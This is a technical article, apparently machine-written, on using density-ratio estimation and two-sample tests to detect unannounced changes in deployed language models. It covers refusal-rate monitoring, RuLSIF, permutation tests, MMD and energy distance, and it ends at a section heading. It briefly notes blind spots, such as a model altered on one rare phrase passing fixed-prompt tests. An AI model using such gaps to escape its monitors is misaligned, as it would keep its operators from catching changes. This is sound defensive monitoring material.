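# Density-ratio and two-sample tests for detecting changes in deployed AI models

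## What does it mean for a deployed model's behavior to change?

Two-sample tests are statistical procedures for judging whether two sets of data came from the same probability distribution. Density-ratio estimation, a closely related method, estimates how much more likely each observation is under one distribution than under the other. Researchers now also apply two-sample tests to deployed AI models, especially large language models, which read a text (the prompt) and write a reply (the output) one token, or piece of a word, at a time.

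These tests are useful because a deployed model does not stay fixed. Most people reach a language model through an endpoint, meaning one model as served by one provider through a programming interface (API), and the provider can change the model behind it without changing the endpoint's name. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, traced the name deepseek-chat, which stayed the same for nineteen months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Chishti and Oyinloye (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, warn that an unannounced update can break functions, formatting or safety constraints in a product that a company has built on someone else's model. The usual health checks miss such changes. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, point out that an endpoint can be up and fast while its outputs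 drift far enough to break the software that reads them.

### Input shift and behavior shift

Write x for a prompt and y for the output. A log of conversations is then a sample from the joint distribution

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x),

where p(x) gives how often users send each prompt and p(y|x) gives how likely the model is to answer that prompt with y. Data collected while the model was taken to be normal make up the reference sample, and p' denotes their density. Newer data make up the current sample, with density p. The density ratio between the two splits the same way:

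p(x, y) / p'(x, y) = [p(x) / p'(x)] × [p(y|x) / p'(y|x)].

An input shift, in which people send different prompts, moves the first factor away from 1, and a behavior shift, in which the model answers the same prompts differently, moves the second. The machine-learning literature calls these covariate shift and concept shift, and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing in the Face of Distributional Shift* (2021) sets them out in this notation. *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts* (2021) gives an additive version. If t records which of the two samples an observation came from, the information that a prompt and its output together carry about t equals the information in the prompt alone plus whatever the output adds once the prompt is known. The first term measures input shift and the second measures behavior shift, and a log can contain any mixture of them.

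A change in the prompts a model receives can easily be mistaken for a change in the model. Suppose a model refuses 2% of ordinary prompts and 52% of risky ones, and that 4% of prompts in the reference period are risky. Out of 10,000 prompts, it refuses 192 ordinary and 208 risky ones, for a total of 400, or 4%. If the risky share then rises to 12%, the same model refuses 176 ordinary and 624 risky prompts out of 10,000. Its refusal rate doubles to 8% solely because the mix of prompts changed.

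| Situation | Risky share of prompts | Refusal rate, ordinary prompts | Refusal rate, risky prompts | Refusal rate in live traffic | Expected refusals on 200 fixed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference period | 4% | 2% | 52% | 4% | 54 |
| More risky prompts, same model | 12% | 2% | 52% | 8% | 54 |
| Same mix of prompts, stricter model | 4% | 6.2% | 52% | 8% | 58 |
| More risky prompts, laxer model | 12% | 2% | 18.7% | 4% | 21 |

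An operator who watches only the live refusal rate cannot tell whether users are sending riskier prompts or the model has become stricter, since either change produces a rate of 8%. The bottom row is more worrying because the live rate stays at 4% even though the model has started to comply with four in five risky prompts. The change in users and the change in the model cancel out.

The last column shows the remedy, which is to send the same 200 prompts each time, 100 ordinary and 100 risky, and count refusals. Other users' prompts then don't affect the result. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) formalize this approach in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor picks a distribution of prompts π and tests whether π(x)P(y|x) equals π(x)Q(y|x), where P is the reference model and Q is the model behind the API. Because π is the same on both sides, the two can differ only if the models' answers differ.

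A test with fixed prompts doesn't measure behavior on any other prompts, so a model altered to misbehave on one rare phrase would pass. Heavy traffic from users can also slightly change the answers to fixed prompts. Leshin and colleagues note that outputs can vary with the load on the provider's machines even when the user fixes every visible setting.

An operator can often get the same separation from live logs by comparing answers to similar prompts before and after. In the example, splitting the log into ordinary and risky prompts is enough. But the method needs prompts of each kind in both samples. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that the usual measure of behavior shift is ill-defined where the two sets of inputs do not overlap. If an attack brings in prompts unlike any in the reference sample, the logs contain no old answers to compare with the new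 ones. Only an operator who has kept the old model can then produce those answers, by replaying the prompts through it.

### What changes, and who can see it

Abraham and Bucknall sort changes to a deployed system by layer. At the model layer, a provider may fine-tune the model (train it further), quantize it (store its numerical weights at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run) or distill it into another model. At the system layer, the provider may edit the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's text) or change the safety classifiers, search tools or rules that determine which model handles a request. A chatbot and an API may also serve different versions under one name. Leshin and colleagues add changes to the inference engine, caching and hardware that serve the model. Bugs in serving can also change behavior, as they did when they degraded some of Claude's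 answers for weeks in 2025. A provider can also replace the model with a different one.

A system prompt edit is an input shift if x means everything the network reads, but a behavior shift if x means only what the user typed. The second definition suits monitoring better, because users experience the system as a whole and an outsider controls only the typed part. Under this definition, an edit can change p(y|x) without any change to the weights. Such changes can matter for safety. When testing Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests.

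The inputs to deployed models routinely shift by large amounts. In its June Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) reported that about 35% of conversations in its chat and Cowork products were personal on weekdays, compared with just under 50% on weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax requests were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Usage also changes over months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Anthropic's March report, coursework fell from 19% to 12% of Claude.ai conversations and personal use rose from 35% to 42%, partly because of school holidays and an influx of casual users. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports a similar drift, with non-work messages rising from 53% to over 70% in a year. A sensitive test that compares Friday's prompts with Saturday's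 will therefore detect a real difference between weekday and weekend use.

Attack campaigns also begin as input shifts. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) lists new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) among the reasons providers modify their models. A wave of attacks can therefore cause a behavior shift a few days later, and the two shifts will overlap in the log.

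Which changes someone can detect depends on their access to the system. An outside user chooses prompts and reads replies, which researchers call black-box access. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to candidate tokens. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) calls this grey-box access and reserves "white-box" for access to the weights. In the 2025 log-probability study, only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities on request. An outside user can detect behavior shift but not its cause, and cannot detect input shift because they cannot see other people's prompts. Safeguards may also be hidden. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's apology for having first given Fable 5 safeguards that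 users could not see.

An auditor may get closer access to a model than ordinary users do, though often to a different version from the one deployed. The UK AI Security Institute tested the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 5 before release, but on what Anthropic's system card describes as an earlier snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that serve their own models and found none that let an outsider match an API response to the exact version in the safety evaluation. Six of the nine had terms of service that restrict benchmarking, or restrict competitive use broadly enough to cover it. After release, an auditor of a closed model therefore has to sample outputs like anyone else. With an open-weight model, an auditor can do better by running the published weights and using their outputs as the reference sample, as Gao and colleagues do.

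The operator has the weights, a record of what it deployed and when, and all the prompts, so it is the only one of the three that can measure p(x). It can also look inside the network. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic runs a probe on the model's internal activations that screens all traffic for harmful cyber use. But the operator has no record of changes it did not intend, so it too needs tests on outputs. A company that builds on someone else's API can log its own customers' prompts, but it has no more access to the model than any other outside user.

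### The vocabulary of testing

A two-sample test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the reference sample and the current sample came from the same distribution. It summarizes the difference between the samples as one number, the test statistic, and reports a change if that number is larger than chance would plausibly produce under the null hypothesis. The false-alarm rate, or Type I error rate, is the probability that the test reports a change when there is none. Power is the probability that it reports a change of a given kind and size when one has happened.

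The stricter model in the table makes these quantities concrete. Suppose a monitor sends 100 ordinary prompts, counts the refusals, and raises an alarm at five or more. The old model refuses each with probability 2%, so it sets off the alarm 5% of the time by bad luck. The stricter model refuses 6.2% and sets it off about 75% of the time. That is the power, and it means that one such change in four goes unnoticed. Moving the threshold to six refusals cuts the false-alarm rate to 1.5% and the power to 59%. Without more data or a better statistic, fewer false alarms mean more missed changes. (The calculation takes the 2% as known. A real two-sample test has to estimate it from the reference sample, which costs further power.)

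The choice of statistic matters as much as the threshold. If the monitor had counted refusals over all 200 fixed prompts, the expected total would have risen only from 54 to 58. Because the model refuses each risky prompt about half the time, that total varies by about five either way from one run to the next, so the monitor would usually have missed the same change. A test that detects no change is therefore hard to interpret without knowing its power against the change one is worried about.

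Power depends on the threshold, which makes methods hard to compare, so many papers report AUC, the area under the ROC curve. The curve plots power against false-alarm rate as the threshold varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen changed case scores higher than a randomly chosen unchanged one, counting ties as half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. In the 2025 log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues ran 1,000 tests of each original model against itself and 1,000 tests of the original against each altered version, and computed the AUC from the two sets of scores. The 100-prompt refusal count has an AUC of about 0.94 but misses a quarter of the changes at a 5% false-alarm rate, so anyone judging a monitor by its AUC should also consider how many false alarms they can tolerate.

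Refusals are easy to count, but most changes in a model's writing have no obvious thing to count, and two free-form replies rarely match word for word. One common solution is to use an embedding, a vector of numbers that a neural network computes from a text so that similar texts usually get nearby vectors. Leshin and colleagues take a fixed set of prompts, embed several replies to each, and compare the resulting sets of vectors. The test cannot detect changes that the embedding does not capture.

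### One comparison, a past change, or a live alarm

So far the monitor has had two batches, a reference sample and a current sample, both given in advance. It makes one decision, and the false-alarm rate applies to that decision. Gao and colleagues work in this setting, which suits an auditor who wants to know whether an endpoint matches the published weights today.

Finding a past change point is a different task, in which the analyst has a finished record and wants to know when, if ever, the distribution changed. In *Change-Point Detection in Time-Series Data by Relative Density-Ratio Estimation*, Liu, Yamada and colleagues (2012) compute how dissimilar two adjacent stretches of the record are, then move both forward and repeat. A high score marks a likely change. They call this retrospective detection and accept some delay in return for more robust results. Their real-world data were human-activity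 sensor readings, speech and Twitter messages, not the outputs of language models. They did not turn the score into a hypothesis test, because computing significance levels would often take too long, so the score alone does not give a false-alarm rate.

A live monitoring system has to determine whether to raise an alarm as the data arrive. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, defines the alarm time as the first time t at which a detection statistic W_t exceeds a threshold b. Raising b reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real changes. Repeating a one-off test produces too many false alarms. At a 5% false-alarm rate, hourly checks of an unchanged model produce more than one a day on average. Xie also stresses that textbook tests usually assume independent observations, whereas in live traffic users adapt their next prompt to the last reply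 and tools feed their results back into the conversation. A hundred messages from one long exchange carry less evidence about the model than a hundred from separate users, so a test that treats them as equal will raise too many alarms.

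## How does relative density-ratio estimation measure a change?

Suppose an operator sorts a model's replies into answers, requests for clarification, and refusals. In the reference period their probabilities were p' = (0.90, 0.09, 0.01), and now they are p = (0.80, 0.10, 0.10). The density ratio p/p' is 0.89 for answers, 1.11 for requests for clarification, and 10 for refusals. A single refusal is therefore fairly strong evidence of a change, and a single answer is weak evidence against one.

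The Neyman–Pearson lemma gives the best test when the tester knows both distributions and the observations are independent. This test multiplies the density ratios of all the observations and reports a change when the product exceeds a threshold. No other test with the same false-alarm rate has more power. In the example, a monitor that checks 50 replies and raises an alarm at three or more refusals has a false-alarm rate of 1.4% and a power of 89%. Counting refusals comes close to the best test because refusals provide most of the evidence.

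In practice, p is unknown in advance and a monitor has only a sample from p', so it has to estimate the ratio. The lemma no longer guarantees that the resulting test is the best one, but it still gives a good reason to estimate the ratio.

### Estimating the ratio without the densities

Estimating p and p' separately and dividing works for three categories but works badly when x is a long vector, such as an embedding. Densities in many dimensions are hard to estimate, and division magnifies errors in the denominator. For example, estimating a denominator of 0.01 as 0.005 doubles the ratio.

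Liu and colleagues instead follow the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's principle that one shouldn't solve a harder problem as a step towards an easier one. Estimating the two densities is the harder problem here, because they determine their ratio but can't be recovered from it. If a model has not changed, for example, the ratio is 1 everywhere, though the density of the model's replies may be extremely intricate. However, Liu (2013), in *Statistical Machine Learning Approaches to Change Detection*, notes that modelling the densities separately is better when the analyst also wants a description of the data before or after the change, or has expert knowledge about either.

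KLIEP (the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure) is an early direct method. It models the ratio as g(x), a weighted sum of bump-shaped functions, and chooses non-negative weights that maximize the average of log g(x) over the current sample. It also requires g to average 1 over the reference sample, so that g(x)p'(x) is a proper density. An optimizer finds the weights iteratively. Unconstrained least-squares importance fitting (uLSIF) uses the same weighted sum but minimizes the squared error between g and the true ratio, without KLIEP's constraints, so the weights come from a single system of linear equations. *Robust and Sparse Estimation of Unbounded Density Ratio under Heavy Contamination* (2025) treats both as cases of one scheme, in which a convex function sets the penalty for errors. This function is t log t − t for KLIEP and (t − 1)²/2 for uLSIF.

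Both methods estimate the plain ratio, which has no upper limit. If the old model never refused, the ratio for refusals is infinite. Even if its true refusal rate was 1%, a reference sample of 100 replies has a 37% chance of containing no refusals. With continuous data, the ratio between two bell curves of equal width and different means also grows without limit in one tail.

Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, solve this by mixing some of the current distribution into the denominator:

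r_α(x) = p(x) / q_α(x), where q_α(x) = αp(x) + (1 − α)p'(x) and 0 ≤ α < 1.

This relative density ratio is at most 1/α, a value it takes where p' is zero and p is not. Setting α = 0 gives the plain ratio.

### The RuLSIF calculation

RuLSIF, or relative uLSIF, fits a model to r_α by least squares. The model is a weighted sum of kernels, one for each of the n current observations x_1, …, x_n:

g(x) = θ_1 K(x, x_1) + … + θ_n K(x, x_n), with K(x, x_ℓ) = exp(−‖x − x_ℓ‖² / 2σ²).

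This Gaussian kernel equals 1 when x coincides with x_ℓ and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a speed set by the width σ. The method chooses the weights θ to minimize the expected squared error over the mixture,

J(θ) = ½ ∫ (g(x) − r_α(x))² q_α(x) dx.

The true ratio r_α is unknown, so it may seem impossible to compute this error. Expanding the square removes the difficulty. The cross term is −∫ g(x) r_α(x) q_α(x) dx, and since r_α(x) q_α(x) is just p(x), it equals minus the average of g under p. The term that contains only r_α doesn't depend on θ. Writing E for an expectation under p and E' for one under p', what remains is

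J(θ) = (α/2) E[g²] + ((1 − α)/2) E'[g²] − E[g] + constant.

Samples are enough to estimate every term. Let A[·] be the average over the current sample, A'[·] the average over the reference sample, and K_ℓ the kernel centered on x_ℓ. Define a matrix H and a vector h with entries

H_ℓm = α A[K_ℓ K_m] + (1 − α) A'[K_ℓ K_m] and h_ℓ = A[K_ℓ].

RuLSIF then minimizes ½θᵀHθ − hᵀθ + (λ/2)θᵀθ. The last term penalizes large weights, and λ sets its strength. Setting the gradient to zero gives (H + λI)θ = h, where I is the identity matrix, so the solution is

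θ = (H + λI)⁻¹ h.

In the three-category example, the weights can easily be calculated by hand. Let K equal 1 for two replies of the same kind and 0 otherwise, with one center per kind. H then has the mixture probabilities αp + (1 − α)p' on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, h is p, and the weight for each kind of reply is p / (αp + (1 − α)p' + λ). With λ = 0, this is the relative density ratio. At α = 0.1 and λ = 0, the weight for refusals is 0.10/0.019 = 5.26. A penalty of λ = 0.01 reduces it to 3.45 but lowers the weight for answers only from 0.90 to 0.89. The penalty shrinks the estimate most for rare outputs, which may be the most important ones for a safety monitor to detect.

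The formula can produce negative weights, although a true ratio is never negative. A common fix is to set negative weights to zero after solving. *Machine Failure Detection Based on Projected Quantum Models* (2026) does this when using the plain ratio to compare machine data with a normal sample.

The analyst chooses σ and λ by cross-validation. This means splitting both samples into parts, fitting the weights on all but one part, computing J without its penalty term on the part left out, and repeating this for each part. The analyst then keeps the pair of settings with the lowest average J. Liu and colleagues try five widths, from 0.6 to 1.4 times the median distance between observations, and five penalties, from 0.001 to 10. With five parts, this takes 125 fits for one direction of one comparison. The analyst can't choose α in the same way, because changing α changes the target function,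 and errors against different targets are not comparable.

### From the ratio to a score

To get a single number, Yamada and colleagues measure how far the relative density ratio is from 1 on average. Their relative Pearson divergence is

PE_α(p‖p') = ½ ∫ (r_α(x) − 1)² q_α(x) dx = ½ E[r_α] − ½.

The second form follows from expanding the square and again using r_α q_α = p. It gives a very simple estimate: average g over the current sample, subtract 1 and halve the result. Yamada and colleagues generally recommend a longer formula,

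−(α/2) A[g²] − ((1 − α)/2) A'[g²] + A[g] − ½,

which converges faster as the samples grow. The simple estimate can be slightly better when both the sample and α are small.

Some papers define the divergence without the factor ½. Liu and colleagues omit it from their definition of the relative divergence but include it in their estimator. The factor doesn't affect which comparison scores highest, but an alarm threshold set under one convention will be off by a factor of two under the other.

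The formulas give the following values for the three-category example. The standard deviations are approximations from Yamada and colleagues' large-sample variance formula, with 200 replies in each sample.

| α | Upper limit of the ratio | Ratio for refusals | Divergence | Standard deviation of its estimate | Divergence if p' = (0.90, 0.10, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 10 | 0.411 | 0.40 | infinite |
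| 0.1 | 10 | 5.26 | 0.178 | 0.11 | 0.410 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.82 | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.026 |
| 0.95 | 1.053 | 1.047 | 0.00012 | 0.00004 | 0.00015 |

At α = 0, refusals account for almost all of the divergence, and the noise in the estimate is about as large as the divergence. If refusals were absent from the reference distribution, the plain divergence would be infinite, but the relative versions would stay finite. The divergence falls from 0.411 at α = 0 to 0.020 at α = 0.5, but the noise falls even faster, so a monitor with α = 0.5 is not twenty times less sensitive. Scores computed with different values of α are still not comparable.

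The divergence also depends on which distribution is in the numerator. With p there, it responds strongly to outputs that have become common and weakly to outputs that have become rare. If refusals in the example fell from 10% to 1% instead of rising, the divergence at α = 0.1 would be 0.041 instead of 0.178. A monitor that used only this direction would be much less sensitive to a fall in refusals than to an equal rise.

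Liu and colleagues show the same effect on an artificial series whose standard deviation drops from 2 to 1 and later returns to 2. One direction of the divergence registers the drop and misses the rise, and the other does the opposite. They therefore fit the ratio twice and add the results:

score = PE_α(p‖p') + PE_α(p'‖p).

In the example, this gives 0.219 at α = 0.1, whether refusals rise or fall. At α = 0.5, the two true divergences are always equal because both directions use the same mixture and the two ratios add up to 2 at every point. The estimated divergences can still differ.

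### How large should α be?

In theory, a larger α makes the ratio easier to estimate. Yamada and colleagues prove that the main part of the estimation error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the size of the smaller sample, multiplied by a factor that grows with the largest value of the true ratio. That value can be infinite for α = 0 but is at most 2 for α = 0.5. When nothing has changed, this part of the error vanishes and the estimate approaches zero faster, at a rate slightly slower than 1/n.

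Their variance result concerns models with a fixed number of parameters and no penalty. Writing Var and Var' for variances under p and p', the variance of the longer estimator is approximately

(1/n) Var[r_α − αr_α²/2] + (1/n') Var'[(1 − α)r_α²/2],

where n and n' are the sizes of the current and reference samples. The number of parameters doesn't appear, so a complex model should add little noise to the divergence. However, the result holds only for large samples and only if the model can represent the true ratio exactly, which is doubtful for the density ratio of real text. It also covers only the divergence. The estimated ratio at an individual point can still overfit, so an operator should be careful about using it to pick out which replies have become more common.

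Too large an α, on the other hand, can smooth a real change away. A little algebra shows that

r_α(x) − 1 = (1 − α)(p(x) − p'(x)) / q_α(x),

so the whole deviation from 1 shrinks as α approaches 1. At α = 0.95, the true ratio for refusals is only 1.047 even though refusals have become ten times as common. With exact category counts and no penalty, a test could still pick up so small a deviation. But a penalty of λ = 0.01 turns 1.047 into an estimate of 0.948, which wrongly suggests that refusals have become slightly rarer. Yamada and colleagues found a similar problem in tests on bell curves, where α = 0.95 sometimes did badly because the fitted ratio was hard to tell from a constant. When the two curves differed in their means, the middle value of 0.5 worked best.

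The advantage of α = 0.5 is less clear on real data. Yamada and colleagues took ten classification datasets with 2 to 21 features and compared a sample from one class with a sample in which half the observations came from another class. They turned the divergence into a test by randomly reshuffling observations between the samples, which the next section explains. On average, the test missed the difference 46% of the time at α = 0, 42% at α = 0.5 and 52% at α = 0.95, but α = 0.5 did better than α = 0 on only four of the ten datasets.

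The false-alarm rates were also too high. When both samples came from the same class, tests with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% reported a difference in 7% to 11% of cases on average, with the lowest rate at α = 0.5. This version of the test computes the divergence in both directions and uses whichever gives stronger evidence of a difference, so it has two chances to raise a false alarm.

The best α also depends on the task. When Yamada and colleagues used the ratio to find individual outliers, α = 0 did best on one-dimensional artificial data and α = 0.95 on ten-dimensional data, though the differences were small. The gap was larger on newsgroup posts represented by 100 word counts, where one comparison gave an AUC of 0.77 at α = 0.95 and 0.63 at α = 0. Finding outliers is a different problem from deciding whether two samples differ, so these results don't show that a text monitor should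 use α = 0.95. A value between 0.1 and 0.5 is a reasonable start, but an operator should try several on the kinds of change they want to catch.

### The change-point experiments

Liu and colleagues applied the symmetrized score to time series, with α = 0.1. They treated each subsequence of 10 consecutive values as one observation, so the method could detect changes in rhythm as well as in level. They then compared adjacent windows of 50 subsequences. Neighboring subsequences share nine of their ten values, so they are far from independent, but the convergence theory assumes independence.

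The four artificial datasets each had 5,000 time steps with a change every 100. The changes affected the mean, the variance, the correlation between two variables, or the frequency of a wave. The human-activity data came from portable accelerometers, and the task was to find when a person switched between activities such as walking, jogging and climbing stairs. The speech task was to find where speech began and ended in noisy recordings. The table gives the average AUC over 50 runs for each artificial dataset and over ten recordings for each real one.

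| Data | RuLSIF | uLSIF | KLIEP | Best method not based on density ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumping mean | 0.848 | 0.763 | 0.713 | not tested |
| Scaling variance | 0.846 | 0.806 | 0.623 | not tested |
| Switching covariance | 0.972 | 0.943 | 0.904 | not tested |
| Changing frequency | 0.844 | 0.801 | 0.602 | not tested |
| Human activity | 0.977 | 0.902 | 0.900 | 0.944 |
| Speech | 0.940 | 0.863 | 0.638 | 0.815 |

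RuLSIF had the highest average on every dataset. On the artificial data, the methods ranked in the same order when Liu and colleagues varied the window from 25 to 75 and the subsequence length from 5 to 15, and α = 0.2 gave similar results to α = 0.1. These results are good evidence that bounding the ratio helps. Liu and colleagues say it is still unclear how the better convergence of the ratio estimate leads to better detection, and they leave open how to choose the window and subsequence lengths.

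These AUC values don't have the usual meaning, however. Liu and colleagues count each peak of the score above a threshold as an alarm, and an alarm as correct if it falls within 10 steps of a true change. Their "false positive rate" is the share of alarms that are wrong, not the false-alarm rate. An operator therefore can't work out from an AUC of 0.977 calculated this way how often an unchanged model would set off the monitor.

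The difference is large when changes are rare. Suppose a detector raises one wrong alarm per 1,000 steps and catches 90% of changes. If a change happens every 100 steps, as in the artificial data, only 10% of its alarms are wrong. If a change happens every 100,000 steps, it raises about 100 wrong alarms for each correct one. Deployed models change much less often than the series in these experiments, so the published figures make the method look more practical for monitoring them than the experiments can establish. Since Liu and colleagues set no significance threshold, an operator would also have to calibrate one on data from a period without changes.

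The data were also simpler than text. The artificial and human-activity series had one or two dimensions, so each subsequence was a vector of only 10 or 20 numbers, whereas a text embedding often has hundreds or thousands. Liu and colleagues also applied the method to the daily use of ten keywords on Twitter during the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and the score peaked near several major events. But they picked those events for illustration and did not compute an error rate.

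### Neural-network versions

A Gaussian kernel depends only on the distance between two observations, to which every dimension contributes equally, so dimensions that contain only noise make a change harder to detect. A neural network can learn to ignore those dimensions. It can minimize the same loss J by gradient descent, but the solution no longer has a closed form. *Deep density ratio estimation for change point detection* (2019), an early example of this approach, replaces the kernels with a deep network and reports better change-point detection as a result.

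In *Generalization of Change-Point Detection in Time Series Data*, Hushchyn and Ustyuzhanin (2020) kept the RuLSIF loss with α = 0.1 but replaced the kernel model with either a small neural network or 100 boosted decision trees (trees fitted one after another, each correcting the errors of those before). They fitted each model on half of the data and computed the score on the other half. On three artificial datasets, the network had a higher AUC than the kernels, with increases from 0.867 to 0.950, from 0.760 to 0.833 and from 0.843 to 0.941. Their AUC treats each time step as a case, so it can't be compared with Liu and colleagues' figures. On real data, the network did worse than the kernels, with an AUC of 0.825 against 0.844 on the brightness of stars with orbiting planets and 0.942 against 0.971 on earthquake recordings. The trees beat the kernels on all five datasets. The kernel baseline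 was fairly weak, with only 10 kernels and widths that differed by factors of ten, so better tuning might have closed some of the gap.

Hushchyn, Arzymatov and Derkach (2020), in *Online Neural Networks for Change-Point Detection*, adapted the approach to data that arrive in sequence. Their method updates two networks, one for each direction of the divergence, on small batches from the present and from a fixed time earlier. It uses each pair of batches once, so the amount of computation grows only in proportion to the length of the series. They report F1, which combines the share of changes found with the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector. The new method and kernel RuLSIF both scored 0.97 on simple jumps in the mean, but on noisy particle-physics data with 21 features the new method scored 0.76 and RuLSIF 0.23. However, Hushchyn and colleagues used the true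 change points to tune the settings of all the methods. An operator who doesn't know when the model changed can't do this and should expect lower scores.

Bounding the ratio also matters more with neural networks. Kumagai, Iwata and Fujiwara (2021), in *Meta-Learning for Relative Density-Ratio Estimation*, point out that training pushes flexible models to fit the extremely large values that a plain ratio can take. In their method, a network turns each observation into an embedding of 100 numbers, and the closed-form RuLSIF solution, with α = 0.5, gives the weights on those numbers. They train the network on many related datasets so that its embeddings work well when the new samples are tiny.

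Kumagai and colleagues used the new method to detect whether two small samples of handwritten digits or spoken letters came from the same class. With one observation in each sample, kernel RuLSIF did no better than chance, with AUCs of 0.48 on digits and 0.50 on letters, while the new method reached 0.84 and 0.96. With five observations in each, the new method no longer had an advantage, and both methods scored at least 0.97 on both tasks. Different digits are also much easier to tell apart than two versions of one language model.

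*Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) uses relative density ratios to evaluate generative models, but for numerical stability it fits the ratio through a different bounded measure, the squared Hellinger distance. The most direct way to apply RuLSIF to a deployed language model would be to embed replies from the reference and current periods and solve the linear equations on those embeddings. Kumagai and colleagues' results suggest that training the embedding for the comparison could help when replies are few, but an operator would need many related datasets to train it on, such as replies from earlier versions of the model.

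## How do other two-sample tests work, and how do they compare?

An operator can't decide whether to raise an alarm from a relative Pearson divergence of 0.178 alone, because the estimate is rarely exactly zero even when the model hasn't changed. The permutation test shows how large a score tends to be when nothing has changed. It works for almost any score, so it can also be used to compare RuLSIF with other methods.

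### The permutation test

Yamada and colleagues turn their divergence into a p-value as follows:

1. Compute the score from the reference and current samples.
2. Pool all the observations, shuffle them, and deal them into two new samples of the original sizes.
3. Compute the score again from the shuffled samples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, say 999.
5. Find the share of the 1,000 scores, including the original, that are at least as large as the original. This share is the p-value, and the test reports a change if it is 5% or less.

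Suppose the reference sample has one refusal in 100 replies and the current sample has ten in 100, and the score is the number of refusals in the current sample. When the replies are shuffled between the two samples at random, the current sample gets ten or more of the 11 refusals about once in 200 shuffles, so the p-value is about 0.005. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) note in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* that the procedure keeps the false-alarm rate at the chosen level for samples of any size.

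This guarantee requires the operator to treat the shuffled samples the same way as the original ones. If the operator used cross-validation to choose σ and λ for the original split, they have to do so again after each shuffle. With 125 fits per score, computing 1,000 scores would take 125,000 fits for one direction of the divergence. The operator can reduce the number of fits by choosing σ and λ on one part of the data and running the test on the rest.

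The test also assumes that the observations are exchangeable when nothing has changed, meaning that swapping any of them between the samples would give equally probable data. Including several replies from the same conversation breaks this assumption. Suppose each sample contains ten conversations of ten replies, and one current conversation is about something the model always refuses to discuss. The current sample then has ten refusals and the reference sample has none. Shuffling individual replies puts all ten refusals in the current sample less than once in 1,000 times, which looks like very strong evidence of a change. But only one conversation is unusual, and it was equally likely to fall in either period, so shuffling whole conversations gives the correct p-value of 0.5.

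Repeated prompts cause the same problem if each sample has its own prompts and several replies to each. If both samples use the same fixed prompts, the test instead raises fewer false alarms than intended. In the earlier example of 100 ordinary and 100 risky prompts, shuffling all 400 replies together often gives one sample more replies to risky prompts than the other, which never happens in the real design. The shuffled refusal counts then vary too much, so a test with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of about 2% and less power. The operator should shuffle replies only within each prompt.

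*Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (2025) extends the permutation test to the null hypothesis that the density ratio is proportional to a known function. The extended test draws shuffles with probabilities that depend on that function. An operator who knew exactly how the mix of prompts had shifted could use this test to check whether anything else had changed.

### MMD and energy distance

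Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares how similar observations are within each sample with how similar they are between samples. A kernel k, such as the Gaussian kernel in RuLSIF, measures the similarity of each pair. If X and X' are independent draws from the current distribution and Y and Y' from the reference distribution, then

MMD² = E[k(X, X')] + E[k(Y, Y')] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

One can estimate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from averages of the similarity k over pairs of observations. These similarities don't change when observations switch samples, so a permutation test needs to compute them only once. With a Gaussian kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal, so the test can detect any change given enough data.

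With limited data, the kernel determines which differences the test can detect. A Gaussian kernel much wider than the spread of the data responds almost entirely to a difference in means. A very narrow one gives nearly all pairs a similarity close to zero, so the result is mostly noise. The kernel can also compare two texts directly, as in Gao and colleagues' audits of APIs.

Sometimes no single width works well. In *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020) constructed two distributions, each with nine clusters, whose centers matched but whose shapes differed. A Gaussian kernel needs many observations to tell them apart because it measures similarity the same way everywhere. The researchers increased power by training a neural network to provide a kernel that adapts to each cluster. They chose the kernel that maximized MMD² divided by the standard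 deviation of its estimate. Maximizing the MMD alone did notably worse because it ignores how noisy the estimate is.

Energy distance uses distances instead of similarities:

D = 2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X'‖ − E‖Y − Y'‖.

Energy distance is convenient because it has no kernel width to choose, but it is essentially a form of MMD. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, proved that it is a squared MMD with a particular kernel, up to a constant factor. Conversely, every MMD corresponds to an energy distance for some measure of distance. They also found that tests using other distances in this family can be more powerful than the test using the usual energy distance.

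The usual version of energy distance is best at detecting differences in means. *Goodness of Fit Tests Based on Joint Densities of Multiple Sample Statistics* (2026) compares it, on one-dimensional samples of 30 and 42 observations, with a test that uses the mean, variance, skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis (tail heaviness). Energy distance did better only when the means differed, and worse on changes in spread and on a heavy-tailed alternative distribution. An operator worried that a model may become more erratic while its average behavior stays the same should therefore not rely on energy distance alone.

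### Training a classifier to tell the samples apart

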